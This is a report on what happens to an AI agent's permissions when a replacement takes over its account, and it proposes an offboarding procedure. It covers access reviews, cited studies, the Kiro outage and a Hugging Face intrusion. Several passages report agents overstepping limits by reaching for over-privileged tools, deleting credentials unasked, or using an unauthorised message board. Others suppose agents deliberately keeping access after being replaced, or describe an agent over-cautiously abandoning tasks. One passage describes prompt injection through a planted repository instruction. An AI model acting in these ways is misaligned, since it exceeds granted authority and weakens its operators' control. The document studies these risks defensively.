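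In a separate set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish 12 bug fixes after losing permission to publish to the live system. A service that checked only the code accepted all 12, while one that also checked the permission rejected all 12. After 11 of those rejections, the agents published to a test system instead, which they had separate permission to use and which their instructions named as the fallback. The permission check added less than a thousandth of a second on average, so speed is a weak reason to leave it out.

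This kind of check would stop the invented company's successor agent from using a withdrawn approval, but it would still let the agent use the 18 permissions that nobody withdrew when the work ended.

### What these schemes leave open

If the invented company sets the ceiling at all 40 permissions, the proof still holds, and the successor can still use all 25 surplus ones. A ceiling of 15 would exclude them, but the agent would have to stop and wait for a new grant whenever its duties grew. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling. Zhu and Wang's ledger doesn't remove surplus authority either. It prevents authority from multiplying as it passes to successors, but a predecessor with 25 surplus permissions can still pass on all 25.

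None of these schemes covers keys that work outside the checking point. If the successor finds the monitoring vendor's key in a settings file and calls the vendor directly, the request bypasses the monitor and doesn't appear in the ledger. This gap is realistic, since Microsoft says that only two kinds of tool connection in Foundry currently support agent identities and that other tools may use keys or other methods. A company can close the gap for a particular key by keeping the only copy at the checking point, but only if it knows the key exists.

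None of the schemes undoes the predecessor's configuration changes either, and Zhu and Wang explicitly leave out reversing completed actions. If the predecessor opened the billing database to the internet, strangers could still connect to the database without going through the agent's monitor.

### Restrictions that stay with the old account

A new account can give a replacement agent more access than its predecessor had, because the old account may carry restrictions as well as permissions. The old agent's database role at the invented company included the right to delete tables, but the security team may have blocked that operation with a separate rule naming the agent's account. The old agent could then use only 39 of its 40 permissions. If an engineer copies the list of 40 to a new account and overlooks the block, the successor can use all 40.

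Google Cloud keeps rules that deny access separate from those that grant it. A denial that names one agent's identity probably won't apply to a replacement with a different identity, so the replacement could escape a restriction placed on its predecessor. A denial that covers every agent in the organisation will still apply, and Google's own example is written this way. Administrators can also apply a boundary policy to the whole organisation, which limits the resources an agent can reach regardless of its other permissions.

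In Microsoft's system, administrators can attach login restrictions to a blueprint, which then apply to every agent created from it. A replacement created from the same blueprint keeps those restrictions along with the inherited permissions. A team that chooses a new blueprint to avoid the permissions would also lose the restrictions unless it set them again.

Spending limits can reset too. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, an independent re-root keeps the old revocations and the overall limit on what active agents may hold, but it starts a new spending record. If the old agent had spent 90 of its 100 units and the new grant is also for 100, the two agents could spend 190 in total. The company may want this, since someone had to approve the new grant, but that person should know how much the old agent had already spent.

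## Why inherited access goes unreviewed

At the changeover, someone at the invented company could go through the old account's 40 permissions, keep the 15 that the work needs and carry over any restrictions. IT departments call this an access review, in which a responsible person confirms or removes each permission. Financial and health regulations require many organisations to review staff permissions, usually once a year (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, 2024).

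Nobody appears to have studied what happens to access reviews when one agent replaces another. The evidence comes from reviews of staff access and surveys about machine accounts, such as service accounts, so applying it to a change of agent is an inference.

### A change of model sets off no leaving procedure

When an employee leaves or changes roles, the personnel department typically sends the system administrator a form or report, and the administrator removes the old access, according to *Rethinking User Access Certifications* from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. Replacing one AI model with another doesn't trigger such a notice.

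Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) cites a survey in which fewer than a quarter of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities.

The missing notice may matter less than it seems, because news about staff doesn't always reach the right person either. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, describes a review at a large European company in which a manager marked two employees' permissions for removal because both had left in the past month. A system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four of their other permissions. A company that reviews every account each quarter would also reach the agent's account within three months, even without a notice, but somebody would still have to know enough about the account to judge whether it should keep its access.

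### Nobody clearly owns the account

A supervisor usually reviews an employee's access, but an agent may have no supervisor. One team uses it, another chose the model, and the engineer who opened the account may have moved on.

Philip Shteyn, technology chief at Offroad, told SC Media that organisations often don't know who owns a machine account, why it exists or what would break if they removed it. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also found persistent gaps in the ownership of AI identities. Neither source shows how many agents lack an owner. Shteyn's remark is an impression, though other practitioners in the same article describe similar problems.

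Naming an owner for each agent may not get its access reviewed. A company could quickly register the person who pays for an agent and would complain if it stopped, but that person wants the agent to work, and surplus permissions never stop it from working. The owner may also not understand what they are approving. Groll notes that managers reviewing their own staff may not grasp what a particular permission allows.

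### The reasons for old permissions are hard to recover

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (*To authorize or not authorize*, 2014) interviewed people about access reviews and concluded that a reviewer needs to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. At the invented company, that history includes the night an engineer gave the agent write access to repair the billing records. The engineer may remember it, but the agent's explanation of why it needed the access may exist only in an old session, if anyone kept it.

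Replacement agents should have one advantage over people who take over a job. A departing manager's memory is lost to the company, but the company can copy an agent's notes to its successor, as Zhao and Zhao did in their trial. The successor could then look up why each permission exists.

Reviewing inherited access depends on what the notes contain. Ding and colleagues point out that condensing an agent's memory can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, even though the summary still scores well on tests of general recall. A reviewer who read only "repaired billing records" could not tell which ticket the repair belonged to or whether the agent still needs write access.

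Ding and colleagues also counted how often research on persistent agents deals with authority, which they define as what permits a stored item to influence an action. Of the 435 works they surveyed, 72 dealt with authority, 269 with retrieving stored information, and 27 with undoing the effects of bad information.

The researchers call these counts estimates for mapping the field. Most of their searches targeted work on control and recovery, so the shortage of such work is unlikely to come from looking only at memory research. The counts measure researchers' attention and may not match what commercial products do. Still, a company that wanted its agent's memory to record who approved each permission, and why, would find little published work to build on.

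### Removal can cause a visible outage

Reviewers in real organisations approve too much access, partly because removing a permission is riskier for them than keeping it, according to Baumer and colleagues. People notice quickly when a reviewer removes a permission that someone needs, and that reviewer alone is responsible. Keeping an unneeded permission has no immediate effect, and the reviewer shares the blame with everyone who approved it in earlier reviews. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, found that whether access decisions favour business or security depends on the decision-maker's circumstances. A reviewer responsible for uptime would presumably lean towards keeping access.

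#### The incentive in numbers

Suppose the reviewer at the invented company examines one of the 25 surplus permissions and can't be certain it is surplus. All the figures are invented.

| Choice | Chance of trouble | Loss if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission for good | 2%, once | $50,000 outage | $1,000 now |
| Keep it | 0.01% each year | $5 million breach | $500 a year |
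| Remove it on trial | 2%, once | $2,000 outage | $40 now |

Multiplying chance by loss gives an expected cost of $1,000 for the outage (0.02 × $50,000) and $500 for the breach (0.0001 × $5,000,000). The company would pay for either accident, but the outage would come within days and be blamed on the reviewer, while the breach might come years later, after the reviewer has changed jobs.

Keeping the permission is also cheaper for the company at first, because permanent removal pays for itself only after two years. Keeping one surplus permission for the old agent's 14 months of service costs about $583, so a reviewer who considers only the current agent's service has a sound reason to leave the permission in place. If a second agent inherits it and also serves for 14 months, the total reaches about $1,167, which is more than removal would have cost, but no single reviewer has to consider that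 total.

The incentive to leave permissions in place grows with the number of permissions. If the outages are independent, removing all 25 has about a 40% chance of causing at least one outage, while keeping them has about a 0.25% chance of leading to a breach each year. Few people would volunteer for that clean-up, even though keeping the permissions costs the company an expected $12,500 a year.

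A trial removal reduces the cost of an outage to $2,000 because the reviewer can restore the permission when something fails. The expected cost is then 0.02 × $2,000 = $40, which the company recovers in about a month. Trial removals of all 25 permissions have an expected cost of $1,000, the same as permanently removing one.

Some products already support this. Okta's *Security access reviews* says that reviewers can restore access they revoked earlier, as long as the review is still active. This helps less with a job that runs once a quarter, which might not fail until the review has closed. The $2,000 figure also holds only if whoever notices the failure knows which permission to restore.

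The breach figure also matters a good deal. A survey reported in MSP Channel's *The emerging threat of identity-related breaches in 2026* found an average recovery cost of $1.64 million and a median of $750,000. At the median, keeping the permission costs only $75 a year, so permanent removal would take more than 13 years to pay off, while a trial removal would still pay off in about six months. The case for a trial is therefore less sensitive to guesses about breaches than the case for permanent removal.

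#### What organisations report

Fear of breaking things also affects how organisations handle credentials. Rotating a credential means replacing it so that old copies stop working. According to the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), 92% of organisations fail to rotate most of their machine credentials on a 90-day cycle. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reported that SANS, which trains security staff, surveyed more than 500 security professionals. About 85% of them were in the United States.

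The 92% appears to include every organisation except the 8% that rotate more than three quarters of their credentials that often. If so, it includes organisations that rotate, say, 60%, as well as the 15% that don't know their rate. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) gives a clearer figure, reporting that 59% rotate fewer than half of their machine credentials each quarter. SANS says sponsors supported the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

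SANS often attributes the delay to fear that a new credential will break a service account and cause downtime, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. Neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine says how many respondents gave that reason. Rotation also differs from access review, because a company can replace a key every month without asking what it is for.

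Delinea's survey asked more directly about access that stays open. The research firm Censuswide questioned 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all of whom were using or piloting AI:

| Statement about standing access for machine accounts and AI agents | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| It is necessary to meet uptime expectations | 74% |
| It increases risk | 73% |
| Security teams often accept it under operational pressure | 68% |
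| The organisation lacks viable alternatives | 59% |

If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 47% consider standing access both necessary and risky. Many organisations are therefore keeping access they know is risky.

The 59% is harder to interpret. When Delinea asked for the single biggest barrier to reducing standing access, only 15% chose a lack of alternatives, while 25% chose performance or reliability. Some respondents may have alternatives that they don't trust to keep systems running. Delinea commissioned the survey and sells products, so it benefits if readers are worried by the results. Respondents also judged for themselves whether the access was "necessary", and the survey did not test what would happen if they switched it off.

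About a quarter of Delinea's respondents said that when security conflicts with speed, their organisations temporarily disable controls or grant standing privileges. Gerald Auger, a security specialist quoted in the report, said that controls disabled this way "will never be re-enabled".

### What reviewers do with a list of permissions

Even an organisation that does review access may remove very little. Groll's dissertation includes data from a quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The review asked 855 people to make 71,464 decisions about 10,891 employees, or about 84 decisions each:

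| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

A low removal rate could mean that the access was mostly correct. Baumer and colleagues asked 10 experts how much access is surplus in medium-sized and large organisations, and their average estimate was 22.8%. If the same share was surplus at this company, the reviewers removed at most about one surplus permission in 18. But the experts were guessing about organisations in general, and a company that reviews access every quarter may have less surplus than most.

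Groll and his co-researchers also looked for individual mistakes. They modelled each reviewer's past decisions, then checked each approval by a vote among the models of the other reviewers, giving more weight to reviewers with experience of similar cases. For one large application with 36,181 decisions, the method flagged 33 approvals as suspicious, and company experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. The researchers had set the method to flag only the clearest cases, so 30 is a poor guide to the total number of errors. The experts attributed some of the mistakes to haste or a wrong click.

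Fear of blame cannot fully explain over-approval, because reviewers over-approve even when they face no blame. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students a list of 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department, with a document describing what each team did. Exactly half of the permissions were surplus. Students who saw no preselected answer kept 57.8% of the permissions on average, which means they kept roughly 20 surplus ones and removed roughly 7 needed ones. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people prefer to leave an existing arrangement as it is.

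For another group of students, the software preselected "remove" for every permission. They removed more access, keeping 51.8% of permissions, which was close to the correct share, but their decisions were no more accurate overall.

The experiment does give some support to reviews. Of the 102 students, 99 improved the list, taking 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision. But they had a clear description of the work, which a reviewer of an inherited agent account may not have. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions doesn't necessarily help. One of the experts recalled a company that required a written note with each decision, and one reviewer there entered question marks every time.

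There is little research on this. In *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, Kern (2026) writes that he knows of no work outside his dissertation that assesses whether review decisions are correct. He co-wrote the company study and the student experiment. He and Baumer work for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment.

### When use looks like need

Automatic checks could do some of this work for people, but drift checks miss access that someone merged into the infrastructure files. Other tools check whether anyone uses the access. One practitioner's checklist in SC Media recommends disabling unused machine identities automatically. Oleria's *Access reviews are broken, but they don’t have to stay that way* describes a commercial product that recommends, based on usage data, whether reviewers should approve or reject access. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned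 Access Control* (2026) describes a research system, OPMonitor, that compares permissions with a baseline inferred from logs to look for those that were over-granted.

Checking usage is sensible, since a rule that disables accounts after 180 idle days would catch many of the dormant agents described earlier. But usage data shows what an agent did, and a reviewer wants to know what the agent's duties require. In the PocketOS case, usage data would have shown the domain token in active use when the agent deleted the database.

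A replacement can make this problem worse. Suppose the invented company has a tool that flags any permission unused for 90 days, and on the day of the changeover it flags all 25 surplus permissions. The successor starts by exploring its surroundings. It lists storage folders, reads some database tables and opens a few old repositories, which uses 10 of the 25 permissions. The tool now flags only 15. The other 10 are still surplus because the agent's duties have not changed, but the tool will not flag them again for at least 90 days.

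This is an inference from how such tools work, and no study appears to have measured whether successors renew old access in this way. It is plausible because the test of tool choice mentioned earlier found that agents use access they don't need. A reviewer who saw the recent dates might also struggle to find out what caused them. In Delinea's survey, 80% of organisations could not always tell why a machine account had taken a privileged action.

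An agent that is exploring mostly reads, though, so its right to delete tables would probably stay unused. The tool would then keep flagging some of the most dangerous permissions. That protection disappears if the tool tracks whole roles, because reading one table would count as using the "database editor" role, and the tool would no longer flag the right to delete tables that comes with it.

Usage-based tools can also remove too much, such as a permission needed for an annual job or a rare emergency. The resulting outage would make the team distrust the tool and perhaps exempt the agent's account from it.

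### The case for leaving access in place

Continuity of access is valuable. An operations agent that lacks one necessary permission may fail during its first emergency, when nobody is awake to grant it. If a company changes models every few months, a full review each time could take more work than the reduction in risk justifies.

ISACA says that the more an organisation automates granting and removing staff access, the less a separate review adds, and the review may not be worth doing. The same would be true of an agent whose permissions expired automatically when each job ended. At the invented company they don't expire, so only a review would remove them.

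Some organisations do check machine accounts, but according to ITPro, SANS complains that many still rely on manual reviews and tickets, which can't keep up with the number of accounts. Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption* advises organisations to review these accounts as rigorously as staff accounts. That would be an improvement for an agent nobody reviews at all, but the European company's figures suggest that staff reviews are not very rigorous either.

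Nearly four in ten organisations require a person to approve agents' actions, Greene told Infosecurity Magazine. That person can block a particular misuse of an old permission, but the permission stays on the account, so the next agent can ask to use it.

Ganesh Mallaya of the security company AppViewX told SC Media that teams should replace quarterly reviews with continuous monitoring for unusual events, such as a key being used at 2 a.m. after months of disuse. This could expose a stolen key quickly. Changeovers are harder to monitor because a new agent will behave differently from its predecessor for legitimate reasons. The team would see many alerts in the first few weeks and might start dismissing them, including any caused by the new agent trying old permissions.

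## What a replacement agent can do with inherited access

If nobody reviews the old account, the invented company's new agent starts work with all 40 permissions, including the 25 it has no use for. A bad decision by the new agent can then do as much damage as one by the old agent, though a board that dismissed the old agent for its conduct might think it had dealt with the problem.

### Attempts and access

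An agent does harm through its account only if it attempts a harmful action and the account's permissions allow that action. A new model changes what the agent is likely to attempt but not the account's permissions, so replacing an agent may not restore the owner's control.

Suppose a replacement agent inherits 40 permissions but needs only 15 (all figures here are invented). With all 40, half of its attempts to act outside its duties succeed. Removing the 25 it doesn't need lowers that to a tenth. Some attempts still succeed because the agent can also misuse the permissions it needs.

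| Agent | Attempts per month | Successes with 40 permissions | Successes with 15 permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| More careful successor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Less careful successor | 20 | 10 | 2 |

In this example, switching to the careful successor reduces harm more than removing the surplus permissions from the old agent (0.5 successful harmful actions a month, compared with 1). But the company can decide how many permissions to leave on the account, whereas it learns how careful the successor is mostly by watching it work. If it leaves all 40 permissions in place and gets the less careful successor, replacing the agent doubles the number of harmful actions.

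An agent's access can affect what it attempts, because the agent plans around the options it can see. Santos-Grueiro compared two versions of a coding agent's software that enforced the same rules but showed the agent different ranges of possible actions. Neither version let a forbidden action through, but the software blocked 84 proposals from the agent that saw the wider range and 67 from the other. The comparison covered only four episodes, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that surplus access may prompt some of the attempts.

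### Would a careful successor leave the access alone?

The best argument against worrying about inherited access is that a well-behaved replacement agent won't use it. People and programs already leave most of their access unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. If the new agent uses only the 15 permissions its job requires, the other 25 do no harm.

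*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents behave this way in 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three include one that writes directly to the employee database and one that uses master credentials to alter every company directory at once.

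The first call to each weaker tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service down for maintenance. The agent had five turns to retry, switch to another weaker tool, use a stronger one or stop. Yang, Bu and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%), had the highest rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Rates were often higher for infrastructure tasks, the kind of work the invented company's agent does. On those tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 46.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its highest rate, 7.1%.

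Much of this behaviour occurred after weaker tools failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying a single weaker tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. A replacement agent may encounter many such failures in its first weeks, when a token has expired or a tool is built for requests in the old model's format, but this is an inference because the test did not involve a changeover.

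#### Careful models and what carefulness costs

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They also counted uses of a stronger tool after the agent had tried all three weaker ones. These uses were still unnecessary because every weaker tool worked on its second call. The table shows the five larger models. In the last column, the agent was instructed to use the least privilege necessary, and each tool's description stated how powerful it was.

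| Model | Used a stronger tool too early | Used a stronger tool at any point | At any point, with instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |

The objection holds up fairly well for the first two models. A company that moved from Kimi K2.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would probably see far less use of its surplus access, even if it removed none of that access. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Qwen3.5-397B, perhaps to save money or because of a dispute with the provider, might increase that use about tenfold.

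Caution also meant finishing less work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. An operations agent that stops this way could leave a server down until morning. The least-privilege instruction on its own raised completion to 32.0% and cut the use of stronger tools to 2.0%, probably because it also included a direction to retry. An operator frustrated by a cautious agent's unfinished jobs might be tempted to replace it with a bolder one.

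A company that tests a successor before trusting it with the account would miss most of the problem if everything worked during the trial. In Parkinson and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios when there were no errors and in 70.4% when there were.

General safety training does not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use either. Yang, Bu and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Harm scores fell from 67.4% to 10.5% for one model and from 41.9% to 6.7% for the other, but over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged use from 64.9% to 27.0%.

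All of these are simulations in which the tools can substitute for one another, and newer models have replaced many of those tested. In a real account, much of the surplus access is unrelated to the task, so an agent would have less reason to use it. The rates are useful for comparing models, but not for predicting how often a successor will misuse old permissions.

### Could the successor work out which permissions it needs?

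A careful successor might also tell the company which of the 40 permissions to remove. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller version of this job in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* They gave models 120 realistic command-line tasks. Before starting each task, the model had to list the files it would need to read, change or run. People had reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs checked whether the model's list allowed the task to be completed and whether it allowed an attack to succeed.

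Leading models often wrote permission lists that left out permissions the task required and also included sensitive ones it never used. Giving a model more time to reason did not fix this. Each model erred more consistently in its own way, with some writing lists that were too broad and others writing lists too narrow to finish the work.

Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first go through the task and list everything it might need, then check each entry for a reason to keep it. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

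The invented company's review would probably be harder than this test, because it concerns an agent's continuing duties rather than a single task with a known end. If the successor drew up the list alone, it might keep some of the 25 surplus permissions and give up some of the 15 it needs. Its list would still be a useful first draft for someone who knows the work.

### Honest mistakes

An agent can misuse old access while trying to help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do more than a harmless request calls for. In one of its 500 scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the company's live database credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted the credentials.

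Over about 7,500 runs, the rate of such actions depended heavily on the software around the model. OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1% in one product and 27.7% in another. Changing the model within one product shifted the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. An organisation that changes the model but keeps the surrounding software may therefore see a smaller change in behaviour than it expects.

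Claude Code's rate also depended on written limits. It rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on matched scenarios when Qu and colleagues removed the paragraph that told the agent what the user had authorised. Some platforms discard customised prompt templates when the model changes, as AWS's documentation shows, so a successor could lose the written limit but keep the permission it was meant to restrict.

#### The Kiro outage

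In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to examine their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports both this account and Amazon's reply.

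Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China.

The newspaper's sources mostly describe what the agent attempted, while Amazon mostly explains why the attempt succeeded. Amazon is right that another tool with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to delete it.

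According to the Financial Times, Amazon's staff treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The change did not need a second person's approval, though such changes normally did. An agent used this way also receives any surplus access its engineer has, for as long as the job lasts. Replacing Kiro with another agent would not have narrowed that access. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which restrains any agent an engineer uses.

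Neither report describes this as a succession, with Kiro taking over another agent's account or duties. Amazon had previously relied on a different assistant, Amazon Q Developer, and three employees linked that product to an earlier outage, according to ITC.ua's *ИИ-бот на день "положил" облако Amazon, потому что решил удалить и переписать*. Both tools appear to have used engineers' permissions, but neither report says that the two outages involved the same engineer or system.

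### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An agent can also act on instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email, web page or code repository, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent's access then determines how much the attacker can gain.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but if the user has connected the assistant with an older, broad type of token, it has about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of them can make changes. In a reported case, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this, even if the agent had obeyed the instruction.

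In 508 test cases across six model families, Zhang and colleagues found that approvals left over from earlier work raised the success rate of attacks using planted instructions by up to 35.1 percentage points.

Replacing the agent does not remove the planted text, though a successor that resists these instructions better is a real improvement. If an instruction hidden in a support ticket made the invented company's old agent misbehave, the new agent would find the same ticket in the queue and have the same write access to the billing database. The company might replace a second agent before anyone looked at the ticket.

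### Aims that conflict with the owner's

The remaining possibility is that an agent pursues a goal its owner would not accept. This can look like an honest mistake, because the agent may be trying to finish its assigned task by forbidden means. But an agent that has misjudged its limits may stop when it learns them, while one with conflicting aims has a reason to look for permissions that help it.

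Such behaviour has occurred outside the laboratory. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) recounts an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside investigators reported that about 700 OpenAI agents took part. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks. The agents exchanged information on a message board that nobody had authorised them to use. However, they worked alongside one another and did not inherit their access from agents they had replaced.

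A new agent with no conflicting aims of its own could still take up its predecessor's. In tests of handovers between agents, Wu and colleagues found that successors caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% after inheriting an unsafe plan made for the test. It is unknown how often agents in real use leave such plans behind. Still, the result is a good reason not to pass a dismissed agent's unfinished work straight to its successor, especially with the permissions to complete it.

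Careful behavior in a test is least reassuring when an agent has aims of its own, because it might behave well during the trial and differently afterwards. Limits on access can help even if the company misjudges the agent's motives, but they leave many risks uncovered. An agent that must restart servers to do its job can still take them down, even after the company has removed every permission it doesn't need.

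### Access left by accident and access left on purpose

Almost all the evidence on leftover access concerns accidents, such as someone granting a permission for a repair and forgetting it, or leaving a token in a file after the work has ended. In Santos-Grueiro's controlled test, access that should have ended with one part of a task still worked in all 10 attempts when the software did not revoke it, and in none of 10 when it did. The test prompted the reuse, so it shows that such access remains usable but not how often agents reuse it unprompted.

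A predecessor could also arrange access on purpose, for example by keeping an account open for itself or another agent to use after the replacement. No case of this is publicly known. Agents can create keys and accounts during ordinary work, and the Hugging Face intrusion shows that some have broken rules to complete a task. The idea that an agent could combine these behaviors to keep access after being replaced is an inference.

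At the invented company, the records for the two helper accounts might show the same entries whether the old agent meant the accounts to survive or never thought about it. Either way, the company should close both accounts once it has moved any jobs it still needs.

How far the company should search depends on whether the old agent left the access behind by accident or on purpose. Accidental leftovers tend to be in the systems the agent worked on, so old tickets and the agent's own notes are a good guide to them. If the company suspects that the agent kept access deliberately, it can't rely on those notes. It also has to consider that a helper account or a surviving copy of the old agent could use the access without involving the successor, in which case the successor's good behaviour offers no protection.

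No public incident has been traced to access that an agent inherited from one it replaced. The closest cases involve other kinds of leftover access. PocketOS lost its database through a token from its founder's earlier work. Zhang and colleagues list faults in Gemini CLI, Codex and Meta's Muse assistant that left old authority usable, but none involved one agent replacing another.

Such incidents may be rare, since organisations have been running agents with serious permissions for only a short time. They would also be easy to miss when the old agent and its replacement appear in the logs under the same account name. An investigator could reasonably blame misconfigured access without checking whether the agent had a predecessor.

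## How to replace an agent without passing on surplus access

An organisation can control what a new agent has access to, even though it can't fully predict how the agent will behave. To do so, it has to clean up the old agent's permissions, its credentials and the settings it changed, because dealing with one leaves the other two in place. No standards body appears to have published a procedure for replacing an agent, so the organisation has to build its own from advice on retiring other machine accounts.

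### Guidance on retiring accounts

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security weaknesses, ranks "improper offboarding" first among its ten risks for non-human identities, which are accounts and keys that belong to software. An unofficial Japanese translation, *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, lists excess permissions fifth, long-lived secrets seventh and the reuse of accounts ninth.

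*Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025), OWASP's revision of its offboarding entry, rates the problem as widespread, easy to exploit and hard to detect. In one of its scenarios, which resembles a change of agent, a developer builds an important application and leaves. The new team doesn't know that the application relies on an access key, so the key stays active and unnoticed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* cites the breach at the internet company Cloudflare as a real case of intruders entering through machine accounts that should no longer have existed.

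OWASP advises organisations to review every machine account associated with a departing employee, close those they no longer need, give the others a new owner, and replace any credentials the employee could have seen. It also suggests linking personnel systems to access systems so that a departure starts this process automatically, though a company would need a different trigger for an agent.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists a change of model among the events that should trigger revocation of an agent's access, along with the end of a task and a leaked key. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) that an attacker could swap an agent's model while the agent keeps its credentials. For high-risk agents, it recommends a signed record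 of the approved code and model, and a check that blocks high-impact actions if the running model doesn't match. The same check should catch a replacement made by the company itself, because the new model would need its own signed record.

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They named an existing standard, SCIM, that could create and remove agent identities across systems, but none of their five proposed areas of work was retiring accounts. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments, but its project page, NCCoE's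 *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists no practice guide. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, contains no draft of either. Digital Health Insights reports that the controls assume an organisation already has account management in place, so they may not help much with retiring accounts.

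### Before the changeover

1. Stop new grants. While the company is drawing up its lists, nobody should add permissions, keys or accounts for the old agent. Emergencies will need exceptions, each with a ticket and an expiry date. If the company is dismissing the agent for misconduct, it should first take away the agent's own right to create accounts and keys. The freeze has failed if the list shows 40 permissions and the account holds 41 on the day of the changeover.

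2. List the old agent's permissions and credentials, and the settings it changed. The agent's own notes are the quickest source, but the systems that issued the access are more reliable. These include the cloud platform's list of accounts, the vendor's list of keys, the repository's deploy keys and the log of configuration changes. Surapani and colleagues would also record which sub-agents the agent can create and who is accountable for it. An incomplete list shows up as activity that nothing on it explains, such as requests to the monitoring vendor with an unlisted key.

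3. Work out the successor's needs from its duties. It is tempting to start with the old 40 permissions and cross some out, but then anything nobody understands tends to stay. The company should instead write down each duty, including those that come up once a quarter or once a year, and the permissions it requires. Booth and colleagues treat it as an open question how to do this when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, so the first list will contain mistakes. If it is too short, the agent soon runs into refusals. If it is too long, nothing visibly goes wrong, which is a reason to start short and give the agent a quick way to request more.

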